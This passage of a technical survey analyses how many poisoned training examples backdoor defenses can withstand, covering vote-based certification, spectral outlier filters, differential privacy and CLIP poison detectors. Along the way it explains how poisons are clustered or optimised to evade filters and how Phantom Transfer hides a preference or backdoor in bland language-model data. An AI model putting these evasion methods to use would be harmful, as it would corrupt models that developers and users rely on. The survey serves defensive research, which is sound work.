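Where the conjecture holds, partition aggregation is optimal up to a constant factor. The defender trains N/n models on n examples each. With the most data-efficient learner, most models are right, so the right answer leads by a constant share of the votes. Suppose N is one million and n is 1,000, which gives 1,000 models. If 800 vote for the right answer and the other 200 agree on a wrong one, the lead of 600 votes certifies the answer against 299 poisons. The conjectured limit for any defense is a constant times N/n, and N/n is 1,000 here.

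A defender can then gain at most a constant factor from a better defense, but can gain much more by lowering n. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding automatically chosen distortions of the training images. The resulting models matched the accuracy of the old ones with half as much data on CIFAR-10, and with a quarter to a third as much on the traffic signs of GTSRB. The defenders could therefore use more partitions without losing accuracy. At similar certified accuracy, the number of poisons the vote could withstand roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB, about as the N/n rule predicts. The new models also trained for three to five times as many passes over the data, so the distortions may not explain all of the improvement.

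The conjecture also implies that any defense that clearly beats the vote must contain a more data-efficient learner. Wang and colleagues found such a case in a defense that classifies an image by its nearest neighbors in the training set. It tolerated many more poisons than partition aggregation when low accuracy was acceptable. They then used a similar nearest-neighbor learner, with the same hand-designed image features, for the individual models in the vote, which made the vote about as robust as the nearest-neighbor defense.

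### An attack that replaces about √N examples

A different theorem applies to any deterministic learner, but only if the attacker's goal sometimes happens without an attack. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, consider an input that the learner gets wrong with probability q, because it occasionally draws an unlucky training set. They prove that an attacker who sees the whole training set can reduce the chance of a right answer to r by replacing at most

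√(N × ln(1/(q × r)))

examples. The replacements all have correct labels, so checking labels wouldn't reveal them.

Coin tosses show why the square root appears. In 10,000 tosses, the number of heads typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, and about 1% of sequences have 5,116 heads or more. An attacker can turn a sequence with 5,000 heads into one of these by changing 116 tosses. Similarly, almost every training set differs from some unlucky one in only about √N examples.

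To raise the probability of an error from 1% to 99%, the formula gives about 215 replacements for 5,000 examples, 3,000 for a million and 30,000 for 100 million. The number exceeds 250 once the dataset has more than about 6,800 examples, so this theorem doesn't explain how 250 documents can succeed in a huge dataset. The theorem also applies only if a clean model already has some chance q of making the error, and the formula gives a larger number as q shrinks. It therefore fits backdoors badly, because a clean model has practically no chance of sending a user's credentials to one particular attacker.

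The same logarithm explains how a vote can tolerate far more than √N poisons. Suppose each model in a vote is independently right 60% of the time on some input. With 1,000 models, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most about two in a billion, and it shrinks exponentially as the defender adds models. If the number of models grows in proportion to N, so does the number of replacements in the formula.

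Defenders can't rely on the attack being too slow to compute, either. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gives an efficient attack that decides whether to replace each example as it arrives, without knowing the later ones. This attack requires the targeted error to occur with constant probability even without poisoning. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) extends the efficient attack to much rarer errors. It also notes that the attack doesn't contradict the guarantees of robust statistics, which concern parameters or overall error rather than one particular bad outcome.

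### When tolerance grows and when it stays flat

What more data does for a robust learner depends on what happens to n. Take a vote in which the right answer always leads by 60% of the votes, and compare a task that always needs 10,000 examples with one that needs 1% of the dataset, however large the dataset is:

| Training-set size (N) | Poisons certified if n = 10,000 | Poisons certified if n = N/100 |
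|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 | 29 |
| 1,000,000 | 29 | 29 |
| 10,000,000 | 299 | 29 |
| 100,000,000 | 2,999 | 29 |

If n stays fixed, the vote can certify against 250 poisons once there are about 8.4 million examples. If n grows in proportion to N, the defender can never train more than 100 adequate models, so the protection stays the same.

Under compute-optimal training, the number of poisons a model tolerates can stay flat because developers enlarge the model along with the data. Suppose that V equals the number of parameters and that each token counts as one example. At 20 tokens per parameter, V/N is 1/20 for every model, and Hanneke and colleagues' upper limit on the error becomes 42k/20, or 2.1 times the number of poisoned tokens. One poisoned token pushes that limit above 100%, whether the model has 600 million parameters or 13 billion. Their theorem concerns independent examples with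 two labels, so this calculation shows only how the limit scales.

However, the conjecture's n depends on the task, not the model's size, so a larger model doesn't need more data to learn an old task. The required n grows when developers want a larger model to learn new abilities that it can acquire only from a larger dataset. If an ability takes the whole dataset to learn, n is close to N and N/n is close to 1 at every scale.

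Souly and colleagues' compute-optimal models were trained on 12 billion to 260 billion tokens, about a 22-fold range. A robust learner that could withstand at most 250 poisoned documents at the smallest size would withstand about 5,400 at the largest if n stayed fixed, but only 250 if n grew in proportion to the data. The near-constant count in the experiments resembles the second prediction. But growing models can't be the whole explanation, because the required number of poisons also barely changed in the fine-tuning experiments, which kept the model the same and increased the clean data a hundredfold.

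Ordinary training also differs from Gao and colleagues' vote. It fits one model to all the data, so that model trains on all 250 poisons and can learn a pattern that appears nowhere else. In the vote, at least 99.8% of the models never train on a poison. The theorems prove that a learner with growing tolerance exists, but ordinary training isn't that learner. Gao and colleagues also tested four common kinds of model against targeted poisoning and found that the more accurate ones, such as convolutional neural networks, tended to be more vulnerable. Two standard methods for preventing overfitting didn't help. Gao and colleagues suggest that models which memorize their data may be easier to mislead about a particular input.

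Even when nobody attacks, a learner that cannot learn any pattern supported by only 250 examples also cannot learn true facts that appear in only 250 documents. Developers of language models want their models to learn those facts, so they have a reason to prefer a learner that is vulnerable to poisoning.

The theorems of Gao and colleagues and Hanneke and colleagues also don't cover backdoors whose trigger never occurs in the clean distribution, because, like those of robust statistics, they guarantee correct answers only on most inputs from that distribution. The conjecture applies to single inputs, so it can cover one that contains a trigger, but n then depends on how the learner treats unfamiliar strings. If the learner ignores them, the trigger doesn't change n. But if it needs examples of a string to learn that the string is meaningless, no amount of ordinary text is enough.

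### Some behaviors may be easier to protect than others

The conjecture defines n separately for each input, so the same training set may protect some predictions much better than others. Wang and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits. A one is usually easier to recognize than a six, an eight or a nine, so it should tolerate more poisons.

The difficulty of the task also matters. In Wang and Feizi's ImageNet experiments, a model trained on one-sixteenth of the data lost about four-fifths of its accuracy when its first choice had to be right, but only about a quarter when the right category had to be among its top 100 choices.

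By the same reasoning, refusing a harmful request may need far less data than writing good code. Suppose a developer has 100,000 fine-tuning examples and a pretrained model that learns to refuse from 100 of them. The developer could train 1,000 copies, and a lead of 60% of the votes would certify a refusal against 299 poisons. If good code took 50,000 examples, there would be data for only two copies, which can't certify anything. This is an inference from the definition of n, and none of these papers measured how many examples refusals or code require. Souly and colleagues found that about 100 clean examples greatly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language, which is some indirect evidence that a pretrained model can learn a simple rule from very little data. However, the pretrained model itself must be trustworthy. A model trained from scratch would need far more than 100 examples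 just to learn to understand the request.

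## Tests of outlier removal when poisons are rare

A developer who wants to train one model on all the data can try to remove the poisons first. Documents that teach the same hidden behavior share some feature, which may make them detectable even if each one looks ordinary. A filter's ability to find 250 of them in a huge dataset depends on whether it scores each document separately or compares it with the rest of the data.

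### Finding a trigger in a network's features

The defense in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* makes use of the network that the attacker has corrupted. A trigger predicts the attacker's label very reliably, so training makes the network respond strongly to it. Two images that differ by one pixel can then have very different representations, meaning the lists of numbers that a later layer of the network computes for them. The defense works as follows:

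1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poisons.
2. For each label, compute the representation of every training image with that label, and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which these representations vary most, known as the top singular vector.
4. Score each image by its squared projection onto that direction, which is the square of its distance from the average along it.
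5. Set an upper limit on the share of poisons, ε, and delete the images with the highest scores, up to a share of 1.5ε under each label.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the images that remain.

The method resembles the filter for robust mean estimation, except that it deletes its full quota of points however small the variance is, while the filter stops once the remaining outliers barely move the mean.

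Tran, Li and Madry prove a condition under which the scores separate poisons from clean examples. Suppose that a share ε of the examples are poisons, and that the clean and poisoned representations each have variance of at most σ² in every direction. If the squared distance between the two means is at least 6σ²/ε, then some cutoff along the top direction has less than a share ε of the clean examples beyond it and less than a share ε of the poisons short of it. For 250 poisons, the required distance grows with the square root of the dataset:

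| Examples (N) | Poisoned fraction (ε) | Distance that guarantees separation |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 11σ |
| 50,000 | 0.5% | 35σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 155σ |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00025% | 1,550σ |

At these distances the poisons add about 6σ² to the variance, enough to turn the top direction toward them. If poisons really lay 1,550σ away, the filter could remove all 250 of them from 100 million examples while losing fewer than 250 clean ones.

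However, the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and a filter may catch poisons that are much closer. The required distance is large because the proof has to allow for clean data with many extreme values. If the clean representations instead follow a bell curve and the poisons cluster around 10σ from the mean in some direction, a cutoff at 6σ along that direction separates them almost perfectly, even among 100 million examples. But the direction is very hard to find, because the poisons add only 0.00025σ² to the variance along it, and almost any irregularity in the clean data will add more than that to some other direction.

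### Results with 250 and 500 poisons

On CIFAR-10, Tran, Li and Madry tried 18 combinations of labels and triggers, each with 250 and with 500 poisons added to the 5,000 images under one label. Their results add up to 116 of 4,500 poisons (2.6%) missed by the filter in the runs with 250 and 19 of 9,000 (0.2%) in the runs with 500, so each poison was about twelve times as likely to escape when there were half as many.

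Most of the poisons that the filter missed belonged to backdoors that the network had learned relatively badly. In the runs with 250 poisons, 12 of the backdoors fooled the undefended network on at least 95% of triggered images, and the filter missed at most one poison for each of these. The weakest backdoor worked on 74% of triggered images, and the filter missed 57 of its poisons. Those 57 were too few to restore the backdoor, since triggered images fooled the retrained network only 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. A filter can therefore stop an attack without removing every poison, as long as it leaves fewer than the attack needs.

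The filter also deleted many clean images. With a limit of 250 poisons, it removed 375 images from each of the ten labels, or 3,750 in total, and at least 3,500 of those were clean. Even so, accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 92% and 93%.

The filter needed the learned features to get these results. When Tran, Li and Madry ran it on the images themselves, the signal was too weak to detect. They also tried methods from the same family as Sever, which use robust statistics to protect average accuracy, but these did not reliably find the poisons either.

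Sorting the images by label also helped, because it made the poisons less rare. Web documents have no such labels, so a developer would have to search a far larger and more varied collection or find another way to divide it. In a small test on more varied data, the team merged cats and dogs into a single label, "pets", and added car images with a trigger. The filter still removed every poison, but a label containing two kinds of animal is much less varied than the web.

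### Rescaling the features to expose fewer poisons

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) examined small numbers of poisons more closely, using a single-pixel trigger and one CIFAR-10 label with 5,000 images. The attack began to work at around 64 poisons, and with 125 it fooled the classifier 63% of the time. The older filter removed the backdoor when there were at least 512 poisons but failed between 64 and 256. In that range it made the attack more successful than no defense, because it deleted clean images and left the poisons. Tran, Li and Madry had a better result with 250 poisons, so the filter's recall, the share of poisons it catches, depends on the trigger as well as the count.

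The older filter fails when clean images vary more in some other direction than the poisoned dataset varies in the trigger direction. Suppose the clean representations have a variance of 100 in one direction, for example because of differences in lighting, and 1 in the trigger direction. If 5% of the examples are poisons at a distance of 20, they add about 19 to the variance in the trigger direction, for a total of 20. The filter then picks the lighting direction and deletes images with unusual lighting.

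SPECTRE corrects for this by estimating how the clean data vary, using robust statistics that tolerate the poisons. It then whitens the representations, rescaling them so that the clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, the trigger direction now has a variance of 20 and every other direction a variance of 1, so the poisons stand out. Using SPECTRE, Hayase and colleagues completely removed the single-pixel backdoor at every number of poisons they tested, from 16 to 1,024.

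Attackers can make this harder by dividing the poisons into groups, each with a different pixel as its trigger, and using all the pixels together at test time. The poisons then lie in several directions, and a filter that checks only one will miss some of them. SPECTRE therefore uses a score that gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance but doesn't ignore the others. The table compares this score with two simpler ones, all applied after whitening:

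| Trigger in training | Poisons | Missed, top direction only | Missed, all directions equally | Missed, SPECTRE's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 118 | 3 | 0 |
| Two pixels, in separate groups | 250 | 97 | 69 | 30 |
| Three pixels, in separate groups | 62 | 5 | 22 | 5 |

SPECTRE did at least as well as either alternative in each case, though it missed 12% of the poisons with the two-pixel trigger.

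Whitening doesn't solve the problem when poisons are extremely rare. If the 250 poisons at a distance of 20 were hidden among 100 million examples, they would raise the variance in the trigger direction from 1 to only 1.001, so the estimate of the clean variance would need an error smaller than 0.001. The theorem behind the estimate requires on the order of d²/ε² examples in d dimensions, where ε is the poisoned fraction. For k poisons among N examples, ε = k/N, so k must be at least about d√N. Ignoring constants, 250 poisons among 5,000 examples meet this requirement in up to three dimensions, but among 100 million they don't meet it even in one. A defender can assume a larger fraction than the true one, but then the estimate is less precise. The theorem also assumes that the clean data follow a bell curve.

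Even on CIFAR-10, the network's representations have 4,096 dimensions, far too many for a reliable estimate from 5,000 images. Hayase and colleagues first reduce the number of dimensions, and they report that a moderate choice of 60 can fail completely. Their procedure for choosing the number performed close to the best possible choice in their tests. No one has shown that it works when the poisoned fraction is thousands of times smaller.

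### Do rarer poisons need a stronger trigger?

An attacker with fewer poisons may need a more conspicuous trigger, which would help the filter. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how much stronger the trigger has to be in a very simple model. The data form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each label. The attacker takes a share ε of the points in one cloud, shifts them by the same amount in a chosen direction, and gives them the other label. The size of the shift is the trigger's strength.

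A linear classifier trained on these data gives the trigger direction a weight proportional to ε × strength. Adding the trigger moves an input along that direction by the strength, so it shifts the classifier's score in proportion to ε × strength². To keep this shift the same as ε falls, the attacker has to increase the strength in proportion to ε^(−1/2).

A model that learns features can also respond to the square of an input's position along the trigger direction. Training gives this squared feature a weight proportional to ε × strength², where ε is the poisoned fraction. The feature's value on a triggered input is about strength², so the effect is proportional to ε × strength⁴. As ε falls, the strength needed for the same effect grows only as ε^(−1/4). If an attacker keeps 250 poisons while the dataset grows from 5,000 to 100 million examples, ε falls by a factor of 20,000. The trigger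 must then be about 141 times as strong for the linear classifier, but only about 12 times as strong for the feature learner.

The distance in the lemma of Tran, Li and Madry also grows as ε^(−1/2), or 141-fold over the same range. This distance is a separation in the network's learned features, whereas the attacker's strength is a shift of the input. In this model the learned feature responds to the square of the shift, so the 12-fold stronger trigger that the attacker needs moves the poisons about 141 times as far in the feature. The lemma's distance and the poisons' distance therefore grow at the same rate, and whether the filter works depends on constants that neither result gives for a real network.

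Seddik and Seddik offer their result as a mechanism for the near-constant poison counts that Souly and colleagues found, but it explains only part of that finding. In Seddik and Seddik's model, a trigger of fixed strength still stops working once there is enough clean data. They tested poisoned fractions between 1% and 36%, so applying their scaling to one poison in 400,000 examples is an extrapolation.

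### Poisons designed to pass

Most of the attackers in the tests above used an ordinary trigger and didn't try to evade the filters. Koh and colleagues instead designed poisons to get past five kinds of filter, including ones based on distance from the center of a class, training loss and nearest neighbors. Every earlier attack they tried had failed against these filters. Their own attack raised a movie-review classifier's error from 12% to 29% with 3% poison, even though the defender deleted the most suspicious 5% of each class.

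The main trick was to put the poisons close together. A nearest-neighbor filter that Koh and colleagues tested scored each point by its distance to the fifth-closest other point, so six poisons in the same place all score zero and pass as normal. They prove that for some common linear classifiers with two labels, an attacker can put all the poisons at two distinct points without weakening the attack. Other filters measure distance from an average, which a few poisons can't move much. To get past those, the attacker searches for the most damaging positions inside the region that the filter allows.

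Clustering six poisons is as easy in a dataset of 100 million as in one of 5,000, so an attacker with a fixed number of poisons can do it too. Removing duplicates would catch exact copies but might miss variations. The rise in average error, however, required poisoning 3% of the data, which takes more poisons as the dataset grows.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. Its attack balances the damage the poisons do against how far they lie from the model's normal range of errors. The paper tested three defenses, which were Sever, TRIM (which keeps the examples the model fits best) and Huber regression, a standard robust method. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of these defenses left the model less accurate than using no defense.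 In one illustration, TRIM deleted several genuine points and none of the poisons.

The attackers didn't know which defense they would face, so a better-informed attacker might do even more damage. But stealth made each poison less effective, so the attack needed more of them. The attackers aimed to raise average error and could control a considerable share of the data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that most such defenses require the defender to state the poisoned fraction in advance, and that a wrong guess can harm the model even if no one has attacked it. They propose a filter that needs no preset fraction.

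### Filters that know about the attack

An attacker can hide a preference in a language model's training data so well that even a defender who knows the plan can't find it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to love a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer ordinary questions briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or showed any detectable fondness for it. The remaining answers were short and bland, such as "A software intermediary" in response to a request to explain what an API is. Models fine-tuned on these answers still picked up the preference. GPT-4.1, for instance, often named Reagan when asked about its favorites in a category that included him.

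Draganov and colleagues had a language model screen the dataset after giving it a full description of the attack, including the subject and sample answers. It caught between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisons, depending on the subject. A version without this information flagged at most 1.2% of any poisoned dataset but 7.8% of a clean one, so its warnings did not help identify poisoned datasets. Both filters had worked on more conventional attacks, including one with a strange trigger word, where the uninformed filter caught every poison.

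The preference also survived when another model rewrote every answer. In GPT-4.1, the Reagan attack had a success rate of 80% after the team deleted a random tenth of the data, 64% after the informed filter and 60% after the rewriting. Draganov and colleagues then made a backdoored version, in which hints of Reagan in a question triggered a preference for Catholicism. They poisoned half of its training data, and the backdoor survived both the informed filter and the rewriting.

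Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE also failed, but this is weak evidence about how they handle rare poisons. In the main experiments, every example in the dataset was poisoned, so the filters lacked the clean majority that outlier removal needs for comparison. Both filters also used representations from a general-purpose text model, not from a network trained on the poisons, so they may have lost the amplified signal that Tran, Li and Madry relied on.

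An attacker with only a few documents also can't use this attack. Draganov and colleagues found that its success depended on the fraction of examples that were poisoned, not the number. Using 2,000 poisons among 5,000 examples worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Adding clean data therefore dilutes this attack, unlike the backdoors of Souly and colleagues. Those needed few poisons, but they used a recognizable trigger phrase followed by gibberish or some other obvious misbehavior. Neither team demonstrated an attack that works with a few hundred documents and also evades a filter designed to detect it, which would be much more dangerous than either of theirs.

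### How the dataset changes the result

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and ran more than 3,000 experiments. A defense's success on one image dataset poorly predicted its success on another. One filter, Metasift, kept attack success at or below about 1% on ImageNet while preserving most of the classifier's accuracy, but on the smaller CIFAR-100 it reduced accuracy to around 12%. Most of the other defenses either left the backdoor in place on ImageNet or ruined the classifier.

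Spectral Signatures did much worse on CIFAR-100 than Tran, Li and Madry had reported on CIFAR-10. The table gives averages over several attacks and network designs:

| Poisoned fraction of CIFAR-100 | Attack success rate after Spectral Signatures |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 41% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 5% | 80% |
| 20% | 95% |

Even undefended attacks tend to succeed less often with fewer poisons, so the table doesn't measure how many poisons the filter caught or show that rarer poisons are easier to remove. CIFAR-100 also has only 500 training images per label. If all the poisons carry the same label, a poisoned fraction of 0.5% adds 250 poisons to those 500 images. A fraction of 5% adds 2,500, so five out of six images under that label are poisoned and the clean images are the outliers. The lemma assumes that fewer than half of the examples are poisons, and the filter can't be expected to work when most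 of them are.

Abad and colleagues used each defense's default settings, and they acknowledge that this probably made some defenses look worse than they are. With 0.5% poison on CIFAR-100, the attack success rate also varied widely between repeated runs for more than half of the defenses.

Only about 5% of the surveyed papers tested a poisoned fraction as low as 0.5%. In a dataset of 100 million examples, that fraction would be 500,000 poisons, or 2,000 times as many as the attacker with 250 has. Only 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defense.

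### What a false alarm costs, and what a miss costs

Suppose that a filter which wrongly flags 1% of clean documents also catches 99% of the poisons. With 250 poisons among 100 million documents, the results on average are:

| | Deleted | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 247.5 | 2.5 |
| Clean documents | about 1 million | about 99 million |

The filter is useless as an alarm because it deletes about 4,000 clean documents for each poison. A person who spent one minute on each flagged document would need about eight years of full-time work to check them all. The developer also can't infer an attack from the number of flags, because that number would vary by about 1,000 between similar clean datasets, and the poisons add fewer than 250.

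The filter may still be good enough for cleaning the data. It leaves two or three poisons, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, and the developer loses 1% of the documents. That loss is acceptable if the deleted documents are much like the rest. It is more serious if the filter tends to delete unusual material, such as documents in rare languages or on obscure technical subjects, because deleting 1% of the whole dataset could remove most of that material.

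The attacker can respond by publishing more poisons. If an attack needs 250 poisons to reach the model and the filter catches a share r of them, the attacker has to supply 250/(1 − r). The size of the dataset doesn't appear in this formula. The table applies it to some of the recall figures above, which come from different tasks and only illustrate the scale:

| Recall (r) | Where the figure comes from | Poisons needed for 250 to survive |
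|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | *Phantom Transfer*, informed filter, best case | about 265 |
| 88% | SPECTRE, two-pixel trigger, 250 poisons | about 2,100 |
| 97.4% | Spectral Signatures, average with 250 poisons | about 9,700 |
| 99% | assumed | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | assumed | 250,000 |

If a filter has 99% recall, an attacker must plant 100 times as many poisons to get the same number through. That could stop someone who can edit only a few web pages, but it would matter less to someone who can generate documents automatically and publish them on many sites.

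This calculation treats recall as constant, which is reasonable for a filter that classifies each document separately, such as a language model, because the result doesn't depend on the size of the collection. Filters like Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE have to find the poisons' common direction in the whole dataset, so their recall can fall as N grows. Their recall can also rise if the attacker responds by adding more poisons, as in the CIFAR-10 runs with 500 poisons.

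Even a filter that misses few poisons can fail if the model keeps training and the attacker keeps adding more. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, studied systems in which many users' devices keep training a shared model without handing over their data. The attacker controlled 3% of the participants in each round. Every existing defense they tested, including two versions of SPECTRE, suppressed the backdoor at first, but the attack success rate approached 100% over the course of 12,000 rounds, an effect they call "backdoor leakage". Because the attacker can keep adding poisons, the number that get past the filter grows for as long as training continues. If the attacker were limited to 250 poisons in total, a filter with 99% recall would let through only two or three.

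An average recall of 99% on known attacks may also overstate the share of a new attacker's poisons that the filter will catch. If the attacker has a copy of the filter, or a similar one, they can write many candidate documents, test them privately and publish only those that pass. The filter's recall on the published documents could then be close to zero. But the documents still have to plant the backdoor, and changes that hide a poison may also weaken it, as they did in the regression experiments. To measure how well a filter protects against a few hundred poisoned documents, researchers would have to let attackers optimize for both evading the filter and planting the backdoor, and count how many poisons they need.

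## Prototypes and practice: defenses that do not depend on the poisoned fraction

A filter that looks for a common direction in the whole dataset can lose its signal when 250 poisons become a smaller share of the data. Developers can instead limit how much any example changes the model, compare each example with only a few others, restrict who contributes data, or correct the finished model. None of these methods requires them to know the poisoned fraction, although the training-set size N still affects how much work several of them take or how well they protect the model.

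### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was invented to protect people whose records are in a dataset. The developer adds randomness during training, so that the finished model would have been almost as likely if any one record had been missing. The definition compares two training sets that differ by one example, and considers any outcome, such as "the model sends files to this address when a prompt contains this phrase". Training has a privacy loss of at most λ if, for every such pair of training sets and every outcome,

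probability with the example ≤ e^λ × probability without it

An attacker who inserts k poisons can be treated as inserting them one at a time. Each insertion multiplies the probability of the outcome by at most e^λ, so after k insertions

probability with k poisons ≤ e^(kλ) × probability without them

This is called the group bound. It doesn't contain N, and it holds for any poisons and any trigger, but its exponent grows with every poison. With a privacy loss of 2, which is a strong guarantee by the standards of privacy research, 250 poisons give a factor of e^500, or about 10^217. A probability can't exceed 1, so a factor that large gives no useful limit. The factor stays at or below 2 only if kλ is at most 0.69, which for 250 poisons means a privacy loss of about 0.0028 or less.

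A developer can accept a larger factor if a clean model would almost never produce the outcome. Suppose a clean model has one chance in a trillion of sending files to the attacker's address. A factor of a million would raise that risk to one in a million. Limiting the factor to a million requires a privacy loss of at most 0.055.

However, practical training methods satisfy a slightly weaker definition, which adds a small probability δ to the right-hand side. For k poisons, this term grows to

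δ × (e^(kλ) − 1) / (e^λ − 1)

If δ is 10^(−10), it adds about 0.000004% when the factor is 2, but about 0.2% when the factor is a million. That 0.2% is far more than the one-in-a-million risk the developer was hoping for, so a larger factor is useful only with a much smaller δ.

### Why more data makes a small privacy loss cheaper

Suppose a developer wants to publish the average of N numbers between 0 and 1. Changing one number moves the average by at most 1/N, and random noise with a typical size of 1/(λN) is enough to hide the change. The table shows the noise needed to keep the factor at 2 against 250 poisons:

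| Training-set size (N) | Typical noise in the average |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.072 |
| 50,000 | 0.0072 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00036 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0000036 |

The guarantee doesn't depend on the poisoned fraction, but the noise it requires is proportional to that fraction, k/N. As the dataset grows, the required noise shrinks if the attacker has a fixed number of poisons, but not if the attacker always controls 1% of the data.

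To train a neural network privately, developers usually compute a gradient for every example in a batch, shorten any gradient that exceeds a set length, add the gradients up, and add random noise to the total. A poison can then push the model only a limited distance in each batch, and only in batches that include it. If the batch size, the noise and the number of batches stay the same, a larger dataset size N makes each batch less likely to include any particular example. The privacy loss then falls roughly in proportion to 1/N once it is small. If the developer instead makes the same number of passes over the larger dataset, the privacy loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

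Larger models partly cancel this benefit. The developer adds noise to every parameter, so the total noise grows with the size of the model, while the maximum length of each gradient stays the same. In compute-optimal training, the model grows along with the data, so the harm from the noise shrinks more slowly than the example of the average suggests.

Training with differential privacy currently makes language models less capable. Google's VaultGemma (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model, was pretrained from scratch this way, with a privacy loss of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10^(−10). Google described its abilities as comparable to those of models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier.

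VaultGemma's guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, not whole documents. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, and a document of that length covers parts of at least two sequences. The 250-document attack therefore counts as at least 500 poisons, and the factor is e^1000. Keeping that factor at 2 would require a privacy loss of about 0.0014, roughly 1/1,400 of VaultGemma's. Even under the more favorable of the two rules above, that would require on the order of 1,400 times as much data.

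Such a weak bound doesn't show that 250 poisoned documents would succeed against VaultGemma. Google tested whether the model would continue passages from its training data and found no detectable memorization. But Google also explained that the model can still learn a fact that appears in many sequences, and an attacker who publishes 250 documents with the same message creates that repetition.

### Comparing each example with a small random batch

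Some filters do not lose sensitivity when poisons are rare. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) studied CLIP, a method that trains a model to give an image and its caption similar representations. The researchers poisoned 0.01% of a dataset of 2.3 million captioned images, or about 230 pairs, by adding a small black-and-white patch to the images and giving them captions about bananas. The trained model classified every test image with the patch as a banana.

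Their detector works as follows:

1. Train a CLIP model on the whole dataset, including any poisons.
2. Draw a random batch of 2,048 pairs and compute their representations.
3. For each image, measure the distance to its 16th-nearest neighbor in the batch.
4. Divide this distance by the same measurement for each of those neighbors, and average the results. A high score means that the image is in an unusually empty region.

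The poisoned images form a tight cluster far from everything else. In a search of the whole dataset, each poison's nearest neighbors would be other poisons, so it would look normal. But a batch of 2,048 that includes one poison contains on average only 0.2 others, so the poison's 16 nearest neighbors in the batch are almost all clean and far away. With 250 poisons among 100 million pairs, the average would be 0.005, and the poison would be just as isolated.

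Random batches should also weaken the clustering trick that Koh and colleagues used against an earlier filter, because a random batch would rarely contain more than one of the clustered poisons.

At the 0.01% rate, the detector ranked a random poison above a random clean image 99.86% of the time. Huang and colleagues then used a closely related score to delete the highest-scoring 10% of the data, and retrained the model. The patch no longer worked at all, and accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%. Deleting 1% was enough for this patch, but two of their nine attacks still succeeded 10% to 15% of the time after the 10% deletion.

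The detector did worse when the backdoor was weak. In one test, the patch was added only to images whose captions already mentioned bananas, and the model was a different type of network. The attack worked 19% of the time, and the detector ranked a poison above a clean image only 71% of the time. Tran, Li and Madry had seen the same pattern with their filter.

As with other filters, the number of false alarms grows with the dataset. On average, 0.14% of clean images score higher than a given poison. That is about 3,200 images in a dataset of 2.3 million, and at the same rate it would be 140,000 in a dataset of 100 million.

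Scoring the 2.3 million pairs took 15 minutes on four GPUs. Because the batch size is fixed, the scoring time grows in proportion to N. Training the first model took more compute, about 100 GPU-hours.

The detector also found a backdoor that nobody had planted on purpose. The dataset contained 798 similar images with the same caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. Huang and colleagues reconstructed a pattern from a publicly released model trained on a larger dataset. When they pasted the pattern onto test images, the model matched 98.9% of the images to that caption.

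### Letting the data determine how much to delete

Huang and colleagues still had to choose how much data to delete. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tries to determine the amount from the dataset. It looks for signs that a model would learn the same association from every image-text pair in a group. It uses public image and text models, so the defender doesn't have to train on the poisoned data first.

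TraceGuard computes six features for each image-text pair. Some measure whether pairs with similar images also have similar text. Others measure whether a phrase is repeated often, and whether deleting it would make the text fit the image's neighbors better. If an attacker attaches the same phrase to unrelated images, their texts will be similar even though the images are not.

The method combines these features into five rankings and counts how many rankings place each pair in the top 10%. It then looks for a cutoff, between 1% and 70% of the dataset, that separates pairs with high counts from the rest. Finally, it checks whether a rare shared phrase or a sharp drop in one of the features identifies a better set to delete.

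Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean data. Against models trained on the remaining data, 13 of the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. But one attack still succeeded 94% of the time after TraceGuard removed 91% of its poisons. In a separate test of that attack, removing only the poisons TraceGuard had found left a success rate of 79%, while removing every poison lowered it to 1.6%.

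TraceGuard's results with rare poisons are inconsistent. In the main test of an attack called BadCLIP++, it found every poison, although only about 0.3% of the data was poisoned. When Li and colleagues varied the poisoning rate for the same attack, TraceGuard found no poisons at any of the four rates they tried between zero and 5%, and it deleted 10% of the data each time. They don't explain the difference.

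TraceGuard doesn't need to know the poisoned fraction, but its ability to find poisons still depends on that fraction. Its smallest initial cutoff is 1% of the dataset, or one million pairs out of 100 million. A shared phrase counts as suspicious only if it covers a set portion of that initial group, and 250 poisons would be at most 0.025% of a million pairs. The rule based on a sharp drop can select a smaller group, but only if the poisons stand out strongly in one feature. A fixed number of poisons may therefore become harder for TraceGuard to find as the dataset grows.

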